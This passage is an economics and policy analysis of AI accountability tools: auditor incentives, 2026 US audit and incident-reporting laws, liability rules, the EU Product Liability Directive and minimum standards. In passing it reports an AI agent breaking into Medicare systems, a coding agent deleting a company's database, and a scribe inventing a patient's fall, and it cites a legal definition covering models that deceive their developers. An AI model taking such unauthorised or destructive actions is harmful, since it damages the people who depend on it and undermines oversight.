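Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may worry about losing next year's contract if their report is harsh. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

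For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Its auditors also took measurements that someone else could repeat the same month, whereas an auditor who overlooks a rare fault in an AI product can be wrong for years before anyone finds out.

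Bova and colleagues explain why paying auditors for every unsafe company they catch can fail as a remedy. In their model, a good auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does, but good auditing costs 1 more. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to take care. The government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones and has 1.2 to spend on each audit.

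Suppose the government offers the 1.2 as a bounty for each unsafe company caught. If an auditor invests in good methods, the company behaves safely, so the auditor catches nothing and loses 1. An auditor that does not invest loses nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, companies notice and stop behaving safely, and the market ends up with poor audits of unsafe companies.

Now suppose the government pays every auditor 1.2 but takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor, whose company behaves safely, keeps 0.2 after its extra cost. A poor auditor's company takes risks, the government finds out, and the auditor ends up with nothing, so good auditing is now more profitable. Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that imitate their more successful peers. Where society would benefit from more care, bounties changed almost nothing,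 while payments that the government could take back led many, but not all, auditors to invest in good auditing. The benefit was weaker with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number that build the most advanced models.

The scheme needs a government that learns about the failures auditors miss. In the model it always does. If it learned of only a share $d$ of them, a poor auditor would keep its payment the rest of the time, and good auditing would pay only if the payment $g$ satisfied

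$$g \times d > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g > \frac{1}{d}.$$

When harms are rare, delayed or unattributable, buyers struggle to learn about failures, and keeping auditors honest would be expensive for the same reason. If one missed failure in ten comes to light, the government has to pay the auditor more than ten times the extra cost of a good audit. An insurer that certifies a product and then pays for its failures has a similar incentive to audit it well.

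Auditors can depend on the company they audit for computing and access as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the METR investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The investigators spent six days on site, according to Depp, and had no direct access to the main internal model or to some of the relevant infrastructure. The free credits do not seem to have made them lenient, since their report embarrassed OpenAI, but they could examine only what OpenAI chose to show them.

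### Audit laws and voluntary pledges

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues in general terms that audits can help buyers. An auditor can check a company's claims and report the result without revealing its technology, and purchasing departments can use that result when choosing a supplier. Three American state laws passed in 2026 are meant to create such a system, but as of December 2026 they do not yet require any developer to undergo an audit.

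| Law | What it requires | Date | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for recognising expert auditors, whom companies may choose to hire | By 1 January 2028 | The criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits must register with the state | From 1 January 2029 | A public list of auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |

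California's governor signed both of that state's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) calls the recognised auditors independent verification organisations. They can accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence when deciding whether to suspend or drop that auditor. The threat of losing recognition could work a little like Bova and colleagues' refundable payment, again only if somebody discovers what the auditor missed.

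No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The law requires the state to announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Each organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any particular company, so a buyer will have to ask the vendor for the results.

AB 1405 covers auditors who assess whether companies comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to compromise them. They may not retaliate against staff who blow the whistle, and the public can report misconduct. The report goes to the audited company. A retailer will be able to check that its vendor's auditor is on a list of auditors,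 but the law does not entitle it to read the audit.

Illinois goes furthest, with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires audits from a year later. The audit requirement applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the duty begins, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

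In this governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own written framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company with a demanding framework may therefore get a worse report than one that promised less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A leak of one shopper's address by a customer-service agent falls far below this threshold.

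The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and can remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The firm leaves open whether the public versions will affect vendors that build products on the audited models, or those vendors' customers. That is the main question for the furniture retailer, because a good audit of the developer would give the retailer little information about the permissions and instructions its vendor has given the agent.

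The annual cycle is slow for models that stay on sale for six months, but a separate duty partly makes up for this. Skadden writes that a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and that the report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and cover how far outside evaluators took part.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the profession the Illinois law describes does not exist. Financial auditors know how to examine internal controls, and AI researchers know how models fail, but few firms have much experience of both. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. They may be concerned about safety, and large companies can also easily afford an audit of their own frameworks.

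AI companies have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories and committed Anthropic to allowing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators inside a laboratory could examine a model before its release and after each update, which would help keep their assessments current. They might also have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in. Buyers will benefit directly only if the evaluators can publish unfavorable findings without the company's consent.

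On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A signatory that dropped its auditor would break a public promise, and it would be left to buyers to penalise it by trusting it less.

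### How incident reporting pools experience

Auditors look for failures before they happen, while incident reports record those that have already occurred. Buyers can use incident reports to pool their experience if the reports name the product and someone counts how many tasks it has performed.

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board about any accident and about certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Airlines also report how much they fly, so researchers can calculate accident rates.

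The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, collects voluntary reports of hazards and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA removes names before adding reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to punish people, except when they concern crimes or accidents, and someone who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

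As Depp notes, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. They must do so without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

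The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Starting in January 2027, Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

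| Scheme | Who reports | What | How fast | What buyers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air accidents | The aircraft's operator | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately | Published investigations that name the operator |
| NASA's reporting system | Pilots, controllers, crew and mechanics | Hazards and near misses | Voluntary, within ten days for protection from penalties | Reports without the names of people or airlines |
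| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | No public register |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | An annual summary without names, from 2027 |

Governments learn about disasters through the AI schemes, but buyers learn very little. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only combined, anonymous information. A retailer reading the first annual summary may learn that critical incidents occurred, but not which company's model caused them.

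Reporting deadlines also start only when a company discovers a problem. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But neither limit would have shortened the nearly eight weeks between the break-in and 12 August. California's rule probably would not have applied, since nobody was hurt and the agent obtained only statistics and file names.

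That case shows how high California's threshold is. A disaster that injures more than 50 people will usually reach the newspapers anyway. Buyers most need reports of leaks, wrong payments and deletions that cost one firm $100,000 and would otherwise stay private, and of the near misses that come before them. NASA's system is good at collecting near misses in aviation, but neither AI law routinely requires companies to report them. If the retailer's agent leaks an address, data-protection law may oblige the retailer to notify an authority, but the notice may not identify the AI model involved.

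Lowering the threshold would produce more evidence, but buyers may not be able to use it to compare products. People report candidly to NASA's aviation safety database because the published reports do not name them or their employers. As a result, passengers cannot use the database to choose a safer airline. NASA also warns against using it to calculate how often something goes wrong, since some people report more readily than others. The database improves safety mainly because engineers, airlines and regulators read it and fix the problems they find.

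AI incident reports could also help buyers if they named the product but not the customer. NASA's reports keep the type of aircraft, so an airline can look up problems with a plane it is thinking of buying. Similarly, a retailer could report that an agent leaked an address and give the vendor, model version and permissions involved, while its own name stayed out of the published record. The vendor would have to publish how many conversations its agents handle, as Waymo does with its miles. Vendors would object that rivals could file false reports and that customers would blame the agent for their own mistakes, as Railway and Crane blamed each other's choices over the access token. Somebody would have to check the logs before a report counted against a product.

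## Liability and minimum safety standards

Incident reports and certificates help only if buyers act on them. Liability can work even if they don't, because a vendor that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care. In the earlier lemons example, a good agent cost 70 to supply and a bad one 30, and the bad one did 60 more harm. If the vendor pays for that harm, the bad agent costs it 90 rather than 30, so it supplies the good one. The retailer needs to know only the price, and the result is the same whether the harm falls on the retailer, its shoppers or a stranger.

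Under strict liability, a seller pays whenever its product causes harm. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court requires. A seller that meets the court's standard pays nothing for the harm its product still causes, so its price doesn't reflect that harm and customers use the product too much. The court also has to decide how much care to require, which is hard for a product that changes every month.

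Courts generally impose strict liability on an activity only if it is both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) accepts the danger requirement but rejects the uncommonness requirement, because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. If courts applied the same test to AI agents, strict liability would become harder to impose as more firms adopted them.

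### When the seller pays less than the harm

If skipping a precaution adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster, expected harm rises by $1 million a year, but the vendor may expect to pay much less. Each row of the table adds a limit to those above it.

| What limits the payment | Expected damages per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Victims can trace only a quarter of such disasters to the vendor | $250,000 |
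| Half of the traced claims come after the legal deadline | $125,000 |
| The vendor has only $20 million | $25,000 |

In the last row, the vendor would not spend even $30,000 on a precaution that prevents $1 million of harm. Courts could in theory make up for untraced harm by raising damages, so that a vendor caught a quarter of the time pays four times the loss. But a vendor with $20 million cannot cover a $100 million loss, so raising the damages to $400 million would not make it pay more.

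Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses firms and people who cannot pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000, he points out, will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, the right amount of care $x$ is the amount that minimises

$$x + p(x)\,L,$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of an accident and $L$ is the loss. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets $y$ are smaller than $L$ will instead minimise $x + p(x)\,y$, if it is indifferent to risk and has no insurance.

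Suppose an AI vendor could cause a $100 million disaster. The chance is 10% if it takes no care, and each $2 million it spends on care cuts the remaining chance by 63%. Let $x$ be its spending on care and $y$ its assets, counted only up to the size of the harm, both in millions of dollars. The chance of disaster is then $p(x) = 0.1\,e^{-x/2}$, and under strict liability the vendor does best to spend $x = 2\ln(0.05\,y)$, or nothing if that is negative. The table follows Shavell in ignoring the effect of this spending on the vendor's assets.

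| Vendor's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of disaster | Care under negligence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | 10% | None | 10% |
| $30 million | $0.8 million | 6.7% | $0.8 million | 6.7% |
| $40 million | $1.4 million | 5% | $3.2 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $3.2 million | 2% | $3.2 million | 2% |

The negligence rule does better in the third row because a vendor with $40 million can escape liability altogether by spending $3.2 million on care. Under strict liability, the same spending only makes the vendor less likely to lose everything. With these numbers, a vendor needs about $37 million for the negligence rule to work fully, compared with $100 million for strict liability. However, the negligence rule requires the court to know that $3.2 million was the right amount to spend.

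Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, challenge the view that negligence handles these problems better. They also question whether a firm that cannot pay and a firm that nobody sues will neglect safety in the same way. One reason to expect a difference is that limited assets reduce what a firm pays only for large harms. Suppose a vendor with $20 million can afford only one of two projects. One would prevent $300,000 a year in small leaks, and the other would remove a 1% annual chance of a $100 million disaster. The disaster project prevents more than three times as much expected harm, but because the vendor can pay at most $20 million, it saves only $200,000 a year in expected damages and the vendor works on the leaks. If the vendor had ample money but victims traced only a quarter of each kind of harm, it would choose the disaster project,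 because the savings from both projects would fall by the same proportion.

A firm may also have less incentive to take care when it thinks the state will rescue it or cover its losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this "charity hazard".

One remedy Shavell reviews for the judgment-proof problem is for the government to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this also keeps out some firms worth having. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude owners who could easily pay the expected loss and might have been fairly careful. In a later paper, Shavell (2005) studies such asset requirements alongside compulsory insurance.

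Another remedy extends liability to a richer party that can control the risk, as when employers are held liable for their employees' actions. A small deployer might have $1 million while the provider of its model has billions. Making the provider share the liability would give it a reason to build safeguards into the model and monitor how deployers use it. Shared liability would do less to prevent failures caused by permissions the provider could not see. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, which are costly to impose but can deter people who have no money to lose.

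### What contracts do with the risk

A retailer could ask its vendor to accept liability by contract, but contracts for business software often cap what the vendor owes, commonly at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

Suppose vendor B from the earlier comparison charges $3 a task. At 2,000 tasks a month, the retailer pays $72,000 a year, so under that cap B would owe at most $72,000 for a failure that costs $100,000. B saves $2 a task by being less careful than A, but this causes an extra $9 of expected harm per task. If the retailer can prove every failure, the cap lowers B's extra damages from $9 to $6.48 a task, which is still more than B saves. If there is no cap but the retailer can prove only a quarter of failures, B pays an extra $2.25 a task, which is also more than it saves. If the cap applies and the retailer can prove only a quarter of failures, B pays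 an extra $1.62 a task, so it profits from being less careful.

The cap also binds only the parties who signed the contract. A shopper injured by the agent may still be able to sue the vendor, but the vendor can ask the retailer for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for such claims. If the retailer can see the risk and has enough money, it will press for a safer agent or a lower price. Otherwise, the indemnity moves the cost away from the firm best able to prevent the harm.

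Buyers could learn something about quality from a warranty, in which the vendor promises to pay if the product fails. Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure also covers this use of warranties. If A promises $100,000 for every serious failure, the promise costs it $1 a task, while the same promise would cost B $10. B's carelessness saves it only $2 a task, so it can't match both A's warranty and A's price, and a retailer could choose the safer vendor by comparing the contracts.

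This works only if vendors usually have to pay. When a share $q$ of failures leads to a payment, the warranty costs B only $9q$ more than A, so it keeps B from imitating A only if

$$9q > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 22\%.$$

If buyers can prove only one failure in ten, B can offer the same warranty as A, charge less and still make a profit. B's lawyers might also word the warranty so that it pays out only with proof few customers could produce.

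A warranty is an even weaker signal of safety when a disaster would hit every customer at once, because a nearly bankrupt vendor can offer the most generous warranty on the market and expect to pay little of what it promises. In the earlier example, B had a 5% chance in each period of causing $1 billion of harm across five million tasks. Full compensation would cost an average of $10 a task. But if B has only $20 million, it can expect to pay just $1 million per period, or 20 cents a task.

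Buyers may also turn down a good warranty, and those who most underestimate the risk are the least willing to pay for one. A retailer that believes serious failures happen once in a million tasks will value A's warranty at 10 cents a task, while A needs to charge at least $1 to cover it.

Vendors also have a legitimate reason to limit their promises. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane and Railway disagreed about who should have noticed that the access token was so powerful. A company that promised to pay for every deletion by its coding agent would also pay for customers who kept no backups, and give them less reason to keep any. Vendors can more easily promise to cover losses that customers can do little to cause. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many of their business customers against copyright claims over AI output, subject to conditions. A copyright claim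 also comes from an identifiable owner, so the customer doesn't have to discover the failure itself.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A law can override contracts and make harm easier to prove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states had until 9 December to write it into national law. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the earlier wording, "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. Under that wording, neither the old rules nor the new ones would have applied to a product launched on 9 December.

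The directive defines software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) takes this to include AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

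| Problem | Rule | What the rule leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The seller holds the evidence | A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence | The seller may not have kept any |
| The defect or its effect is too technical to prove | The court presumes it if the claimant shows that it is likely | Small increases in common harms |
| Several firms supplied parts | The manufacturer answers for parts it integrated, and the makers of defective parts can be liable too | Products that the manufacturer did not integrate |
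| The harm surfaces late | Ten years to bring a claim, or 25 for latent personal injury | Sellers that have closed by then |
| The contract caps liability | The cap has no effect against the injured person | Losses of business customers |
| The manufacturer is outside the EU | The importer or authorised representative is liable as well | Firms with too little money to pay |

A court can order disclosure only if the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the seller doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. In the hypothetical case of the AI scribe that invented a fall, the patient's family could demand the draft note and the records of how the system produced it. They could not obtain a recording that the vendor had deleted as a matter of routine, because the duty covers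 only evidence at the seller's disposal.

The directive also lets a court presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The seller can try to rebut each presumption.

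These rules would help the family. If the speech recognition and the language model were parts of the same scribe, the family would not need to show which one produced the false record of a fall. The rules would probably not help patients of the clinic whose scribe raised the rate of serious errors from 2% to 2.2%. The chance that the scribe caused any one of those errors is about 9%, so a court would probably not find that it was the likely cause.

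The deadlines for liability claims suit slow harms better than buyers' contracts do. A person has three years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The ten-year limit runs from when the product went on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new one. A maker can therefore still be liable for a model it retired after six months. The seller also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a later software update, or the lack of a necessary one, caused the defect if it controlled the updates.

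A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. If a product stays under the manufacturer's control, as an AI agent running on the vendor's own computers does, this test covers the whole period of control, so the vendor has a reason to follow new research after release. The defence could still excuse the vendor for a completely new kind of failure, and member states may remove it only under certain conditions.

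The directive may also help buyers learn about product safety, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts in product-liability cases, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. A purchasing department could learn more from a few well-documented judgments than from a hundred anonymous incident reports. But the database will not include settlements or cases that end in a lower court.

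Business buyers gain little directly from the directive. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. Even if PocketOS had been a European company, the directive would not have covered its deleted database. It also would not cover the furniture retailer's mistaken refunds or a shopper's purely financial loss from wrong warranty advice. If the agent's advice led a shopper to assemble a bunk bed that collapsed on a child, the family might have a claim.

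In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault. It could have helped businesses and people whose losses fall outside the product rules. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree, so a retailer still depends on its contract and national law.

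Courts have already dealt with simple cases under existing law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot and the loss was easy to calculate, so the case was much like that of a wrong delivery date, which market discipline can also handle.

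Personal injury claims are harder. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, over her teenage son's death by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, proposed to treat AI systems as products and allow federal claims against their developers.

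### Paying afterwards or regulating beforehand

Safety standards apply before anyone is harmed, while liability applies afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983 working paper; published in a journal in 1984) compares the two on four criteria: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

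AI vendors usually know more than regulators about their own products, which favours liability. Rare disasters favour regulation because they can bankrupt a vendor, and so do harms that surface late or leave no trace, because nobody may sue. Where accidents are rare, liability is cheaper to run, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check safe firms too. But a lawsuit over a small harm, such as one shopper's leaked address, could cost more than the shopper lost.

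*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. The vendor with $30 million in the earlier table illustrates why. Under strict liability, it spends $0.8 million on care. Suppose a regulator with imperfect information requires $2 million, which is too low. The chance of disaster still falls from 6.7% to 3.7%, and expected harm drops by about $3 million for an extra $1.2 million of care. A vendor with $100 million still spends $3.2 million, because it must still pay for disasters.

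Shavell describes another weakness of relying on standards alone in his 1986 article. A firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may launch a product that does more harm than good. Suppose a service is worth $5 million a year before the costs of safety and harm. The vendor spends the required $2 million on safety and keeps $3 million, but the service still causes $3.7 million of expected harm. Under full liability, care and expected harm would together cost the vendor at least $5.2 million, so it would not launch the service.

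Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, emphasise the opposite danger, that courts make mistakes and the fear of unpredictable lawsuits can keep useful firms out of a market. They argue that a safety standard set in advance can reduce this danger if firms that comply face lower damages, or in some cases none. An AI start-up might benefit more from a clear standard than from a lenient one. But a full exemption from damages removes the reason to do more than the standard requires. In the example, the vendor with $100 million would cut its safety spending from $3.2 million to $2 million, and its chance of disaster would rise from 2% to 3.7%.

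Under the EU's product liability directive, if a seller breaks a relevant safety rule, courts presume its product is defective. Compliance protects a seller only if following the law caused the defect, so sellers have to treat the rules as a minimum.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the remedies are not interchangeable. Certification relies on buyers who understand it, while liability raises the cost of selling a poor product even if buyers understand nothing. In the earlier numerical version of their model, 30% of buyers understood the certificate and an upgrade cut the firm's profit from 1.00 to 0.44. Suppose the seller of the basic model must pay damages of 5 per user, half the value of the greater reliability, and buyers ignore these damages when choosing. Upgrading then yields a profit of 2.25, the same as if 80% of buyers had understood the certificate. Minimum standards work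 "directly but bluntly", in the paper's phrase, because they remove the basic model even for people who want it.

### When a minimum standard is worth its cost

Leland made the classic case for minimum quality standards in 1979, building on Akerlof. He found that when buyers know less than sellers, a minimum standard increases welfare in some cases but is not generally the ideal solution.

In the lemons example, a ban on bad agents increases total value when between a quarter and half of the vendors are good. With forty good vendors and sixty bad ones, the good vendors left and the market created 600 of value. A ban would bring them back and create 1,200. Buyers would lose the bad agents, which were worth 40 and cost 30, but they would gain more from the good ones. If only twenty vendors were good, a ban would reduce value, because twenty good agents create 600 and eighty bad ones create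 800. A ban would also reduce value if sixty were good, since the good vendors would have stayed without it.

That assumes bad vendors leave. If they can all improve their agents for an extra 40, the ban creates 3,000 of value, more than the market would create with any mix of good and bad vendors. The example also counts only value to buyers and sellers, so harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for a standard. In a working paper for the FTC, Metzger likewise finds that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable and concludes that a lemons problem alone does not justify one.

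A standard can also make good products cheaper by shrinking the premium in Shapiro's rule. The good agent that cost 70 to supply had to sell for about 80.80 when the worst agent cost 30 and buyers took two years to notice the difference. A standard that removes every agent costing less than 50 to supply halves the saving from cheating and lowers the price to 75.40. But Shapiro concludes that the best standard generally excludes some products some consumers would like to buy. For example, people who use a chatbot to invent bedtime stories might prefer a cheap one even if it gets facts wrong.

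The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets different rules for different uses. Its detailed requirements cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Once these requirements take effect, providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, the Act will usually require little more than telling users that it is a machine. This avoids imposing an expensive standard on harmless uses, but an agent that can pay refunds and read customers' addresses may do serious damage without being on the high-risk list.

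The AI Act also punishes breaches before they cause harm, which is valuable when harms are rare. Suppose that skipping safety work saves a vendor $50,000 a month and adds 0.1 percentage points to the monthly chance of a harm that someone traces to the vendor. Damages would have to average $50 million per harm for the work to make financial sense. If an inspector had a 10% chance each year of noticing the omission, a fine of $6 million would be enough. For most breaches, the act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is whichever is lower, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. Authorities can also make a firm withdraw its system, which may be the greater threat to a small vendor. Both powers deter vendors only if the authorities have enough skilled staff to find breaches.

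New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is closer to the California and Illinois laws. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent.

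Leland warned that an industry that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high, presumably because strict requirements keep out competitors. A developer that writes its own framework under the RAISE Act may instead promise too little, because the framework doesn't bind its rivals and a demanding one gives the state more promises to enforce.

### Disputes over liability and standards

Some economists doubt that liability adds much when sellers already fear losing customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, weigh its benefits for safety, prices and compensation against its costs. They report that for every dollar victims receive, the two sides spend on average more than a dollar on legal expenses. They also cite studies of several widely sold products, none of which found that product liability measurably improved safety. They consider the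 case for product liability weak where market forces and regulation are strong. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* similarly argues that the law should be selective because markets already encourage safer products.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defended product liability law in response to an article by Polinsky and Shavell. In a reply, Polinsky and Shavell complain that their critics credit them with the sweeping claim that all product liability for widely sold products is unjustified. In the original article, they call the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and say the article is not an immediate call to change the law.

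Polinsky and Shavell single out widely sold products because problems with them usually attract the attention of consumers and regulators. Popular AI services are widely sold, but a leak that no shopper can trace doesn't attract the attention that a wrong delivery date does. The argument for leaving these services to the market is therefore strong for the frequent failures of AI agents and weak for those that are rare, delayed or unattributable. Liability is weaker for those failures too. The two economists also accept a stronger case for liability when the victims are strangers, who can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere.

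Law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to go much further. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, and punitive damages when a smaller accident came from a system that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. For example, if there are likely to be 1,000 minor incidents for every $10 billion disaster with the same cause, a court could add $10 million to the damages for each minor incident. A company that could never pay for the disaster could still pay these damages, so it has a reason to fix the fault before the disaster happens.

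Charging vendors extra damages for minor incidents, based on the chance of a disaster, is the most direct answer to the judgment-proof problem, but courts would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If a court assumed one disaster per 1,000 minor incidents and the true rate were one per 100,000, the extra damages would be a hundred times too high. The proposal also assumes that smaller accidents with the same cause happen before disasters. A vendor facing an extra $10 million for each incident would have a powerful reason to hide incidents, so the proposal needs strong duties to report them and preserve evidence.

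Critics of minimum standards worry that rules written in 2026 will preserve that year's practices. A regulator could avoid this by setting a maximum failure rate and letting vendors decide how to meet it. That is hardly practical for rare failures, since it takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. The regulator will probably have to require particular procedures instead, and nobody knows how much most of them reduce rare failures. Vendors may then have to keep paying for those procedures even after they find better ones.

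Standards also favour large firms. If compliance costs every vendor $1 million a year, a vendor with 10,000 customers pays $100 per customer, while one with 100 customers pays $10,000. That can drive out small vendors even if their agents are safe.

Liability without safety standards can favour small firms because they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. In the judgment-proof example under strict liability, a vendor with $100 million spends $3.2 million on care and expects to pay $2 million in damages. A vendor with $20 million spends nothing on care and also expects to pay $2 million, because it can lose no more than it has. It can therefore undercut the careful vendor by $3.2 million a year, even though it is five times as likely to cause a disaster. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 million would remove most of that advantage if the insurer can tell which vendor is careful.

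## Insurance as a judge of AI risk

Insurers are better placed than buyers to tell a careful vendor from a careless one. The furniture retailer sees only its own 2,000 conversations a month. An insurer with a hundred customers of that size using vendor A's agent, and another hundred using vendor B's, would receive about two claims a month from the first group and 20 from the second. The insurer can also refuse to sell a policy until it has tested the agent. It also loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an auditor usually keeps its fee even if its assessment was wrong.

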